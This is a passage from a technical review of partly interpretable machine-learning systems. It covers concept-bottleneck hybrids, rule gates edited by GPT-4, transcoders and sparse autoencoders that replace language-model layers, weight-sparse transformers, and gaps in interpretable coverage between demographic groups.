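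The residual can undo a user's edit to the model. It doesn't always do so, and the user has no way of seeing when it will. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained models on images in which, for example, every table had a dog beside it, and tested them on tables without dogs. They then set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero and rescaled the other weights. Over ten such scenarios, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 75.0% for the concept-only models but only from 65.7% to 71.3% for the hybrids, whose residual could still detect the dog. In another study, which used a richer set of concepts, 30 volunteers chose which concepts to delete, and the two kinds of model gained about equally (9.9 and 9.4 points).

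### Route, Interpret, Repeat

When a residual contributes to every prediction, no prediction is completely explained. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, instead divide the images, as a rule-based hybrid divides the rows of a table. They call the procedure "route, interpret, repeat", and each round has three steps.

1. A selector (the gate) looks at an image's concept scores and either accepts it or passes it on. An "expert" learns to predict the accepted images from their concepts. The two train together to minimise the expert's average loss on accepted images, subject to a minimum coverage.
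2. The expert's predictions come with a logical statement about concepts, such as "solid belly and multicoloured back".
3. The last layers of the original network train again on the images that no expert has accepted, and the result is the black box for the next round.

The rounds stop when the experts cover at least 90% of images or the accuracy of the remaining network falls below 70%.

Ghosh and colleagues plot the coverage and accuracy of each round but don't tabulate them. For a vision transformer (a type of image network) classifying birds, the experts and the residual together are about 92% accurate after the first round, and the residual contributes most of that. With each further round, the experts cover more of the birds and the residual becomes less accurate on the rest. The table gives the minimum coverage they set for each round and the final results for the two tasks they scored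 by accuracy. The last column is calculated from the others and is approximate because of rounding.

| Task and network | Minimum coverage by round | Final coverage | Original network | Experts, own cases | Whole hybrid | Residual, own cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet | 20% in each of 6 | 90% | 88% | 86% | 84% | about 66% |
| Birds, transformer | 20% in each of 6 | 95% | 92% | 91% | 90% | about 71% |
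| Animals, ResNet | 40%, 35%, 35%, 25% | 91% | 89% | 87% | 86% | about 76% |
| Animals, transformer | 20% in each of 6 | 94% | 99% | 97% | 94% | about 47% |

(The minimums can add up to more than 100% because each one counts every image the selector would accept, including those an earlier expert has already taken.)

The whole hybrid is two to five points less accurate than the original network. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the experts don't compromise the network's performance, but they compare the experts' accuracy on the easier 90% or so of images with the network's accuracy on all of them. They also find that the original network does badly on the images left at the end. If it does about as badly there as the final residual, the cost identity gives a loss of $4/0.9 \approx 4.4$ points on the covered birds in the first row. On the animal photographs, an ordinary concept bottleneck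 model covers every image without a black box and equals or beats the hybrid, scoring 88% with the ResNet and 94% with the transformer. The experts are more useful for the birds, where ordinary concept models with the ResNet score 65% to 77%.

Part of the loss may come from the way the residual learns. Under the published formula, the new network should reproduce the previous network's output minus the expert's. Suppose the previous network scores an image 5 for "warbler" and 4 for "sparrow", and the expert scores it 3 and 1. The differences are 2 and 3, so a new network that learned them perfectly would predict "sparrow" where the previous network predicted "warbler". The finished system still uses the new network's output as a prediction. The released code may handle this differently.

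Readability is a bigger weakness. The selector and the experts are all neural networks, though the experts are small, and the selector could send two birds with the same logical statement to different experts. To get a statement for one image, the program keeps the concepts to which the expert gives the most weight, and adds more until the expert makes the same prediction from those alone. The statement is therefore closer to a post hoc explanation of the expert than to a rule that the expert follows. It can also be very long: explaining one rhinoceros auklet takes about 80 of the 108 concepts on average with the ResNet, but six with the transformer.

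Even so, the statements can expose a bad habit. In *Tackling Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), the same researchers trained a network on images where waterbirds usually appear over water and landbirds over land. It recognised 96% of waterbirds on water but 67% of those on land, and the experts' statements for the misclassified birds included "forest". After the researchers removed background information from the network, the two figures were 89% and 91%, and the backgrounds disappeared from the statements. The accuracies are the better evidence here, because the method excludes any concept that the network can't detect with 70% accuracy, so a weakened "forest" could not have appeared in a statement even if the network still used it a little. (The published summary also lists a higher accuracy for the worst group than for the average, 93.7% against 91.0%, which can't be right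 if both describe the same birds.)

*Distilling BlackBox to Interpretable models for Efficient Transfer Learning* (2023) applies the procedure to chest X-rays, then transfers the experts from the first three rounds to images from a second hospital. It leaves out later experts because they handle harder cases. The selector needs further training to route the new patients properly.

### What a concept score can hide

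As with the bird-identifying tree, the explanations cover only what happens after a neural network has estimated the concepts. But a reader can compare the score for "striped wing" with the photograph, which isn't possible with a raw embedding.

The scores may also encode information beyond the concepts they are named after, a problem researchers call leakage. Suppose two species both have striped wings, and the network scores one at 0.91 and the other at 0.97. A person would treat the two as having the same attribute, but a classifier with a large weight on the score can use the gap to tell the species apart, and "striped wing" will still appear as the explanation. Yuksekgonul and colleagues cite two studies from 2021 that found this kind of extra information in concept models trained end to end.

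Leakage makes accuracy poor evidence that the concepts are real. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests this by replacing the concept directions with random ones, freezing them, and training only the final classifier. If the classifier is still accurate with these meaningless scores, then a concept model's accuracy can't establish that its concepts match their names. The algebra suggests that the classifier often will be accurate. With as many independent random directions as the embedding has dimensions, a linear classifier on the scores can reproduce any linear classifier on the embedding. With fewer directions, the scores lose only part of the embedding's information.

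This complicates one of Yuksekgonul and colleagues' results. On CIFAR-100, they replaced the 170 concepts with 527 that they described in words to CLIP, a model that links text and images, and accuracy rose from 52% to 60%. The rise could come from better concepts or from having three times as many. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by 5.6 points although the number of concepts grew only from 170 to 206, so the larger number alone is a less likely explanation there. The proper control would be to test the same number of random directions.

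When Ghosh and colleagues replaced 20 concept scores with the true values for the birds that went to the last two experts, accuracy rose from 91% to 96%. This gives some reassurance that those experts didn't depend mainly on hidden information in the scores, because overwriting it should then have lowered accuracy. Another remedy is to pass on only a yes or a no for each concept, which removes the difference between scores such as 0.91 and 0.97. In Ghosh and colleagues' comparison, models of this kind reached an AUC of 0.71 to 0.73 for fluid around the lungs, compared with 0.79 for an ordinary concept model. On the birds they beat the ordinary model, at 78% to 81% against 65%, so closing the leak doesn't always reduce accuracy.

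Newer methods focus on where the concepts come from. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) extracts directions from the network and has a multimodal language model describe and score them. It then rebuilds each image's embedding from a sparse combination of the selected directions before a linear layer makes the prediction. Sparsity gives the reader fewer concepts per image, but the concepts' names depend on a second opaque model. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) imposes a structure on the concepts without extra training, whereas most of the earlier structured methods it lists needed concept labels, relational graphs or hand-written logical rules.

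### A language model as editor

Rules learned from a table can be accurate and still look absurd to an expert, like the rule that flagged healthy young hearts. Koebler, Thon and Buettner (2025), in *MoRE-LLM*, use GPT-4 to correct such rules during training. Their system has a black box $f$, a set of rules $r$ and a gate with two weights that add up to one:

$$\hat{y} = \begin{cases} g_1(x) f(x) + g_2(x) r(x) & \text{if a rule matches } x, \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

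Rounding the weights to 0 and 1 gives each case to a single model. Without rounding, the two share the prediction, as in PIE.

Training begins with the black box alone. Each round picks eight cases that the gate still assigns to the black box, four where it is confident and four where it is unsure. For each case, an explainer called Anchors writes a rule that imitates the black box on similar cases. GPT-4 may change a rule's thresholds, conditions or predicted class, and in a separate step it may delete rules that contradict each other or common knowledge. One rule predicted diabetes for people who had high glucose, were over 41 and had a body mass index above 35.3. GPT-4 raised the age to 45, and lowered the index to 30 because that is the usual threshold for obesity.

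Nobody checks these edits by hand. The gate does it, by learning from the training data when to use the rules. It gives as much weight to them as it can while satisfying

$$L(\text{hybrid}) \le (1 + \epsilon)\,L(\text{original black box}),$$

where $L$ is the training loss and $\epsilon = 0.1$. While the constraint holds, training pushes the gate towards the rules, and when the loss gets too high it pushes back. The idea of such a limit comes from a 2021 system by Pradier and colleagues, in which people supplied the rules. The finished model runs without GPT-4, but it keeps GPT-4's written reasons to show alongside the rules.

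The table gives the results after three rounds with a small neural network as the black box. RIPPER is an older program that learns only rules.

| Dataset | A rule matches | Gate uses the rules | Hybrid's accuracy | Network alone | RIPPER (2–3 rules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 66% | 13% | 84% | 85% | 80% |
| German credit | 49% | 12% | 69% | 75% | 70% |
| Diabetes | 64% | 14% | 76% | 77% | 71% |

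Koebler and colleagues call the first of these columns "coverage", but for other hybrids the term refers to the second, which is low. Half of the people in the diabetes data match a rule that the gate doesn't use. Because the gate is a neural network, a patient who matches a rule still knows little about which model made the prediction. A rule-based hybrid, where the rules are also the gate, doesn't have this problem, but it would have to use GPT-4's mistakes along with its corrections.

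Limiting the rise in loss doesn't limit the drop in accuracy. On the credit data, test loss rose only from 0.54 to 0.56, well within the allowance, but accuracy fell by six points. Seven in ten applicants in that dataset are good risks, so the hybrid did slightly worse than approving everyone. It also did slightly worse than RIPPER's three rules. The hybrid's rules handled 12% of cases, so by the cost identity they would have to be 50 points less accurate than the network on those cases to account for the whole drop, which is hard to believe. More likely, the network itself changed, since it keeps training alongside the gate. Chance may also have contributed, since the dataset has only 1,000 applicants.

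It is unclear how much GPT-4 contributed. With logistic regression as the black box, its edits raised the gate's use of the rules on all three datasets, from 20% to 41% on diabetes. With the neural network, the gate used the rules slightly more on the census data and less on the other two datasets. The edits also shortened the rule sets, from 21 rules to between 10 and 15 with the neural network. All three datasets are public and widely discussed, so GPT-4 may have known them already, and a hospital's private records would be a fairer test. The written reasons are plausible, but the method does not check whether they are true.

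A mixture of experts can consist entirely of interpretable models. *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) combines shallow decision trees, models with straight-line boundaries and quadratic discriminants (which draw curved boundaries from the spread of each class) in one probabilistic model. An earlier mixture, MoDT, used a linear gate and only trees. Different families of model suit different shapes of data, so a mixture of them might fit data that no single family fits well. It leaves no black-box residual to explain, but the reader has to follow several kinds of model and the gate that weighs them.

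## Can components inside a neural network be replaced?

Researchers can replace one component of a language model with a more interpretable one and keep most of the model's performance, but this is much harder when they replace many components at once. When Anthropic replaced components throughout a small language model, the altered model's top prediction matched the original's on only half of the test prompts.

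Every prediction passes through the replaced component of a neural network, so the interpretable replacement has no separate group of cases on which researchers could compare its error rate with the original's. Instead, they measure how much the replacement worsens the output of the whole network.

### Layers, activations and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. For each token in the text it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which has 2,560 entries in Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. Each layer changes this list twice. An attention sublayer brings in information from earlier tokens, and then an MLP sublayer works on each token separately:

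$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{attention}(x, \text{earlier tokens}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

The MLP is easy to swap because it only adds something to the list. Any function that takes $x_{\text{mid}}$ and produces a list of the same length will fit in its place.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction. Each MLP in Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons, and each neuron computes one activation. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so people can't interpret the MLP directly from its neurons. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space of activations, and hope that each will correspond to one concept.

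### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds a layer's activations from a few active features. For a list of activations $x$, it computes

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The list $z$ has one number per feature, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. $W_{\text{dec}}$ holds one direction per feature, and the $b$ terms are constants. For a token in a French contract, $\hat{x}$ might be the constant plus three times a "French" direction and twice a "legal text" direction. Training minimises

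$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

which is the objective given earlier for transcoders, with $x$ in place of the MLP's output. The penalty on $z$ also shrinks the active features, which distorts them. To avoid this, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty and kept only the $k$ largest entries of $z$.

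Unlike in a concept bottleneck, no one chooses the features in advance. People (or other language models) name each feature afterwards by looking at the text on which it is active.

With an SAE inserted into the running model, the later layers receive $\hat{x}$ instead of $x$. But the SAE doesn't replace any of the network's computation, because the earlier layers still have to run to produce $x$, and they are as opaque as before.

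### Transcoders

The transcoder, which imitates an MLP sublayer, has almost the same form as an SAE:

$$\text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Once a transcoder is in place, the MLP it replaces doesn't need to run. Google's transcoders for Gemma 3 4B have about 262,000 features per layer, compared with 10,240 neurons in the MLP. A reader can hope to follow what a transcoder is doing only because few features are active at a time, about 47 per token in the sparser version.

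Transcoders also make it easier to see how one layer affects another. Let $d_i$ be the direction that feature $i$ adds to the residual stream, and $e_j$ the row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ that determines how strongly a later feature $j$ responds. On the same token, feature $i$ directly contributes

$$z_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

to feature $j$ before the ReLU. If $z_i$ is 4 and $d_i \cdot e_j$ is 0.5, the contribution is 2. Only $z_i$ depends on the text, so a researcher can list a feature's strongest connections from the weights alone. With SAEs on either side of an ordinary MLP, there is no such fixed number, because the effect of one feature on another passes through thousands of neurons and changes with the input.

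In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda tried to work out what features in GPT-2 small respond to from connections and activations, without seeing the text. In one case they guessed that a feature responded to semicolons in academic citations. The text that activated it most included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

### Four ways to measure the damage

A language model's prediction loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0, which rises to 3.1 with a transcoder in place of one layer's MLP and to 8.0 with that MLP removed. The added loss is 0.1. Many papers convert this into the share of loss recovered:

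$$\frac{8.0 - 3.1}{8.0 - 3.0} = 98\%.$$

Perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, still rises 10.5%, from 20.1 to 22.2. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the same uncertainty, so the model is noticeably worse at predicting the next token.

The share recovered also depends on how the layer is removed. Setting its output to zero can damage the model so badly that any replacement looks good by comparison. If fixing the output at its average gave a loss of 3.5, instead of the 8.0 from setting it to zero, the same transcoder would recover only 80%.

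Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues met this problem when they trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream, five sixths of the way through the network. The SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss compared with setting the stream to zero, which erases everything the earlier layers computed. They thought this figure made the SAE look too good, so they instead compared GPT-4 running on the SAE's reconstruction with language models trained on less compute. A model with the same loss would need only 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

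The compute measure has the opposite bias. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a modest rise in loss corresponds to a large cut in compute. The compute measure is still more informative than the share recovered, because it compares the damaged model with one that someone might use.

Researchers also count how often the altered model's most likely next token is the same as the original's. This is easy to understand but crude. If the probability of the top token falls from 90% to 40% and it stays on top, the count registers no change. If two tokens at 31% and 30% swap places, it registers a disagreement. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence avoids this by comparing all the probabilities:

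$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_t p(t) \ln \frac{p(t)}{q(t)},$$

where $p$ comes from the original and $q$ from the altered model. It is zero only if the two are identical. Added loss can be zero even when they differ, since better predictions on some tokens can offset worse ones on others.

### One layer at a time

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and SAEs for GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They put each into its model and measured the loss on 3.2 million tokens of web text. For a given number of active features, transcoders added no more loss than SAEs in any of the models, and their advantage seemed to grow with model size. The comparison may favour transcoders a little, because the researchers tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used it for both.

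Dunefsky and colleagues also studied one task in detail, in which GPT-2 small has to continue "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a two-digit number above 37. Earlier research had found that the MLP in layer 10 is important for this task. They kept only a few of that layer's transcoder features and set the others to zero. With fewer than 24 features, the model did better than with the same number of the MLP's own neurons, and a handful of features recovered most of its performance. Adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply, apparently because it raised the probability of all the years alike. Even the complete transcoder didn't match the original MLP.

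### Every layer at once

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all the MLPs in a model together. The work comes from Anthropic, and the main test used an 18-layer research model with MLPs in 17 of its layers. They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and of every later one. If $a^k$ holds the activations of the features in layer $k$, the substitute for the MLP in layer $\ell$ produces

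$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}.$$

Cross-layer transcoders shorten the explanation a reader has to follow. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. Cross-layer transcoders merged these into features in the first layer.

The largest cross-layer transcoder for this model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token, and an average reconstruction error of 11.5%. With all the MLPs replaced, the model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Agreement on ordinary text could be higher or lower than 50%, because excluding confident predictions probably lowers the figure and excluding the original's mistakes probably raises it.

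This result could occur even if each substitute were fairly good. If each of the 17 substitutes had an independent 4% chance of changing the top prediction, and no later layer changed it back, agreement would be $0.96^{17} \approx 50\%$.

In reality the errors aren't independent, because each layer works on the output of the layers before it. Let $\epsilon$ be the size of the error that each substitute adds, and suppose that a layer given a slightly wrong input increases the existing error by at most a fraction $g$. After $L$ layers the total error is at most

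$$\epsilon\,\frac{(1+g)^L - 1}{g}.$$

With $L = 17$ and $g = 0.1$, that is about $40\epsilon$. If nothing amplified the errors and they pointed in random directions, they would partly cancel and total about $\sqrt{17}\,\epsilon$, or $4\epsilon$. Training makes the larger figure more concerning, because the transcoder learns from the original model's activations but runs on activations that its earlier errors have distorted.

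*DifFRACT* (2026) replaces all 32 MLPs in the image generator FLUX.1[schnell], which passes an image through its layers four times. A small error in each block can build up over 16 layers and four passes into a visibly different picture, so the study compares finished images as well as the output of each block.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a higher figure for language models, with a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model agreeing with the original on 98.7% of tokens. The test used 50 prompts for each stage of a memory task. Such prompts may have quite predictable answers, whereas Ameisen and colleagues deliberately excluded the original model's most confident predictions. We therefore can't use the two figures to measure how much replacement models improved between 2025 and 2026.

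### Error terms and frozen attention

Anthropic's researchers mostly study a corrected version of the replacement model, because a fully replaced model diverges from the original. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* distinguishes the full replacement model, which runs on the transcoder's output alone, from the local one, which adds the reconstruction error back at each layer. The local model is specific to one prompt. It reuses the original model's attention patterns on that prompt (the weights that determine how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the numbers the original used to rescale its activations.

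Ameisen and colleagues added the error terms to stop the drift, so that the features they study respond to the original model's actual activations. They fixed the attention patterns to make the direct effect of one feature on another linear, which lets them split a feature's input exactly into contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. They draw these contributions as an attribution graph.

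As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, the local replacement model can match the original's activations exactly. But if $y$ is the MLP's true output and $\hat{y}$ the transcoder's, the corrected output is

$$\hat{y} + (y - \hat{y}) = y,$$

whatever $\hat{y}$ is. Meaningless features would match just as well, as they would in a concept model whose residual has access to the whole embedding. The correction also requires $y$, so someone has to run the original MLP first. The full replacement model is a partial substitute, and the local one is a post hoc explanation.

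Researchers can test such an explanation by changing a feature and checking whether the original model reacts as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues ranked pairs of features by their predicted influence and by the effect of switching one of them off in the original model, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes in both the local replacement model and the original. The effects pointed in similar directions one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

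How much the error terms matter depends on the prompt. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the prediction traces back to the words of the prompt, and the other 39% starts at unexplained error terms. With ordinary transcoders, only 37% traces back for the same prompt. In another example, a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku, in scrambled spelling and capitals, for password-stealing software, and the model refuses. Almost everything active on the scrambled words is an error term, so the graph can't show what triggered the refusal. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features and an average reconstruction error of 21.7%, but its error seems to have been far higher on this unusual text.

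A replacement with a small average error can still lose important information. Suppose a layer's output contains a strong signal for the topic, with a variance of 99, and a weak one for whether the sentence is negated, with a variance of 1. A transcoder that reproduced only the topic signal would capture 99% of the variance but omit the negation signal.

Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out how the model computed them. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that this prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that token. It probably did so because the earlier "Sally" also followed "Aunt".

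Researchers have begun to replace attention as well. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) replaces both the MLPs and the attention sublayers of a chess model with sparse components. Each replacement captures more than 60% of the variance in the original's output. The attention replacements are weakest in the middle layers.

### Interpretable, or only sparse?

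Sparsity alone doesn't make features meaningful. As Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues point out, an SAE with unlimited features could give every possible list of activations its own feature. It would reconstruct each list perfectly with only one feature active, but a reader would learn nothing from its features.

People find patterns in most features. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features from Pythia 410M without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features, a difference too small to show that either method gives more interpretable features. However, they judged each feature by the text that activated it most strongly, and those patterns may not hold for weaker activations.

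A description can also be broader than the feature it describes. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues mention a feature that responded at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the description "stop" got a high score from an automated test. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", but no feature was active on all of them. For addition, they could check a feature on every pair of two-digit numbers, and they still found that they had mislabelled several. For example, they had labelled one as a feature for sums that end in 5, when it was for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9.

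The most serious doubts come from comparing transcoders with the neurons they replace. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features are near copies of single neurons. In a layer two thirds of the way through Google's Gemma 3 models, these copies account for 58% of feature activity in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the contributions of the copies relevant to arithmetic cut accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

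Many of the other features may be artefacts of training. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting point. When each transcoder had a million features, only 22,000 had a close match in the other run, about as many as the layer's 20,480 neuron directions (counting positive and negative activations separately). Those 22,000 accounted for 14% of the activity. Retraining the transcoder this way would therefore produce a mostly different set of features for the same MLP. With another common training recipe, however, a substantial number of features that weren't copies of neurons did recur.

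A pruned MLP is a simple alternative to a transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski keep only the 50 or so most active neurons in each layer and pass the result through a trained linear map. The pruned MLP reconstructs the original MLP's output less accurately than a transcoder does, but it changes the model's predictions less, as measured by KL divergence. This may be partly because the map was trained with a penalty for changing the predictions, which the usual transcoder objective lacks. Still, Shabalin and Piotrowski could improve the reconstruction further without improving the predictions, so part of what transcoders reconstruct seems not to affect the model's predictions.

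Transcoders keep an advantage over single neurons for very specific concepts. Across 1,500 two-word phrases, the transcoder feature that best detected each phrase was really active on it in 76% of cases, compared with close to zero for single neurons.

Cross-layer transcoders can also produce an account that is easier to read but wrong about how the network works. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy network whose workings are known, that they can turn a computation with several steps into a sum of one-step computations with the same output. The sparsity penalty encourages this. If one feature activates a second, which then produces the answer, the penalty applies to two active features, but it applies to only one if the first feature produces the later layer's output directly.

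### Networks with few connections

Another approach is to train a network to be interpretable from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small models trained on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections.

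They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task they looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do it with everything else fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in dense models with the same loss on the training text. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

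Another circuit led to a correct prediction about the model's mistakes. The model chooses whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and the complete model did fail on long nested lists. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

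The main drawback of weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remains difficult. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues don't expect the method to produce models that compete with the best dense ones.

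Even weight-sparse transformers are only partly readable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports an automated search for a plain description of each weight. The search found descriptions for up to 20–30% of the non-zero weights with a large effect on the loss in sparse models, and for 0–3% of such weights in dense models.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues apply the idea to an existing dense model by training a sparse model alongside it and connecting the two with bridges. A bridge before each attention and MLP sublayer translates the activations of one model into those of the other. Training rewards predictions close to the dense model's when a computation starts in one model and finishes in the other. The sparse layers could then replace dense ones.

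Researchers have so far tested this only on a dense model with four layers. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and sent the change to the dense model through a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar change to a signal for lines that should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These tests did not measure how accurate the dense model would be if sparse layers replaced its own.

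Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, avoid a separate substitute by splitting up the network's own weights. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top},$$

where each $U_c$ and $V_c$ is a single list of numbers. Training looks for pieces of which only a few matter for any given input. The model's output must survive the removal of the others in any combination, including combinations picked to do as much damage as possible. That is a stricter test than matching a layer's output, because a piece that the model secretly relies on would show up when it was removed.

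Their method works on attention as well as MLPs. They report that it needs fewer active parts than ordinary or cross-layer transcoders to reconstruct equally accurately, but they have tried it only on a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The parts are pieces of the network's actual weights, so the researchers could also edit the model by hand, and they rewrote the part that predicts emotions.

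## Who gets the interpretable decisions, and is a partly interpretable system enough?

Coverage is an average, so a hybrid model can give most people interpretable decisions and still send half of one group to the black box. For example, if 250 of 1,000 people belong to a smaller group, the model could send 125 of them to the black box and still give the other 875 people interpretable decisions.

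| | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Coverage | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Sent to the black box | 75 | 125 | 200 |

The smaller group makes up 25% of the population but 62.5% of the people whose cases the black box decides. Its members are five times as likely as members of the larger group to get an opaque decision.

### Measuring the gap

Jabbar Zare and colleagues call this kind of gap Interpretability Coverage Disparity (ICD). If $S_p$ is the set of people in group $p$, and $\Omega$ is the region that belongs to the interpretable model, the group's coverage is

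$$\mathrm{IC}_p = \frac{|\Omega \cap S_p|}{|S_p|}, \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{ICD} = \max_p \mathrm{IC}_p - \min_p \mathrm{IC}_p.$$

In the example, ICD is $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$. A value of 0 means the rules cover every group at the same rate, and 1 means they cover everyone in one group and nobody in another.

ICD is a difference, so it doesn't show relative chances. Coverage of 60% and 20% also gives an ICD of 0.4, but in that case the worse-covered group is only twice as likely to reach the black box. ICD also doesn't account for what the rules predict. Both rules in Wang and Lin's census hybrid predict a low income, so high coverage under that model means that its short rules often classify a group's members as low-income. Someone might reasonably prefer a favourable decision from a black box to an unfavourable one from a rule.

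### How large the gaps are

Jabbar Zare and colleagues measured ICD by age, gender and race on the COMPAS, census and employment data. They retrained each setting of each method on 1,000 random resamples of the training data and kept the distinct models that were nearly as accurate as a reference model with similar coverage. Nearly every combination of method, dataset and attribute showed substantial gaps, and in several the ICD came close to 1. On COMPAS, Hybrid Rule Sets generally covered a smaller share of African-American defendants than of the other racial groups.

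The coverage gap between groups can reach 1, as it does in a Hybrid Rule Set that Ferry and colleagues print for the employment data. The first of its two rules predicts a job for people in the middle age band who have no cognitive difficulty, and the second predicts no job for everyone in the highest band. The rules therefore cover all of the oldest people and none of the youngest, although overall coverage is 64.3%. The three-rule COMPAS list has a similar flaw, because nobody under 24 can match any of its rules.

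Rules can produce a racial gap without mentioning race. Two of the three COMPAS rules apply only to people aged 30 or over with at most three prior crimes, and Rudin found that age and criminal history both correlate with race in such data.

The gaps were usually largest when overall coverage was between 0.25 and 0.75. For each method, ICD rose and then fell or levelled off in six to eight of the nine combinations of dataset and attribute. This is partly because high coverage limits how large ICD can be. If a quarter of people belong to the smaller group and overall coverage is 0.95, ICD can't exceed 0.2, even if everyone left to the black box comes from that group. At a coverage of 0.75, it could reach 1. High coverage gives less protection to very small groups, since a system that covers 95% of people could exclude a group of 5% entirely.

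Jabbar Zare and colleagues also look at individuals. For each person, they calculate the share of the nearly equally accurate models whose rules cover that person, which they write as ICF. Their measure of arbitrariness is

$$1 - 2\,\lvert \mathrm{ICF} - \tfrac{1}{2} \rvert.$$

A person scores 0.6 if 300 of 1,000 models cover them, and 1 if half of the models do. Many people had high scores at intermediate coverage, so whether they got a readable decision depended on which of many similarly good models the owner happened to train.

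### Closing the gap

HybridCORELS already checks that a rule list covers enough people before accepting it as the best so far. Jabbar Zare and colleagues also require the list's ICD on the training data to be at most a chosen limit $\eta$. As with minimum coverage, the search can still extend a list that fails, and the shortcuts the search uses remain valid. Some list always meets both requirements, since a single rule that makes the same prediction for everyone has an ICD of 0.

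With $\eta = 0.05$, ICD on the test data fell substantially for all three attributes. Accuracy dropped slightly in some settings and rose in others, and the lists grew only a little longer. For gender on COMPAS, accuracy barely changed even at $\eta = 0.01$. These results come from charts, which give no average accuracy loss. The comparison includes only models that had passed an accuracy filter, so it may leave out the runs in which the limit reduced accuracy most.

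A small average loss in accuracy can also hide a larger loss for the group that the limit is supposed to help. In the example above, covering 80% of both groups would keep overall coverage at 80%, but it would move 75 members of the smaller group to the rules and 75 members of the larger group to the black box. Suppose the rules make six more errors per hundred than the black box on the 75 people moved to them, and accuracy for the other 75 doesn't change. Overall accuracy then falls by 0.45 percentage points, but accuracy in the smaller group falls by 1.8 points. Anyone who equalises coverage should also check accuracy in each group.

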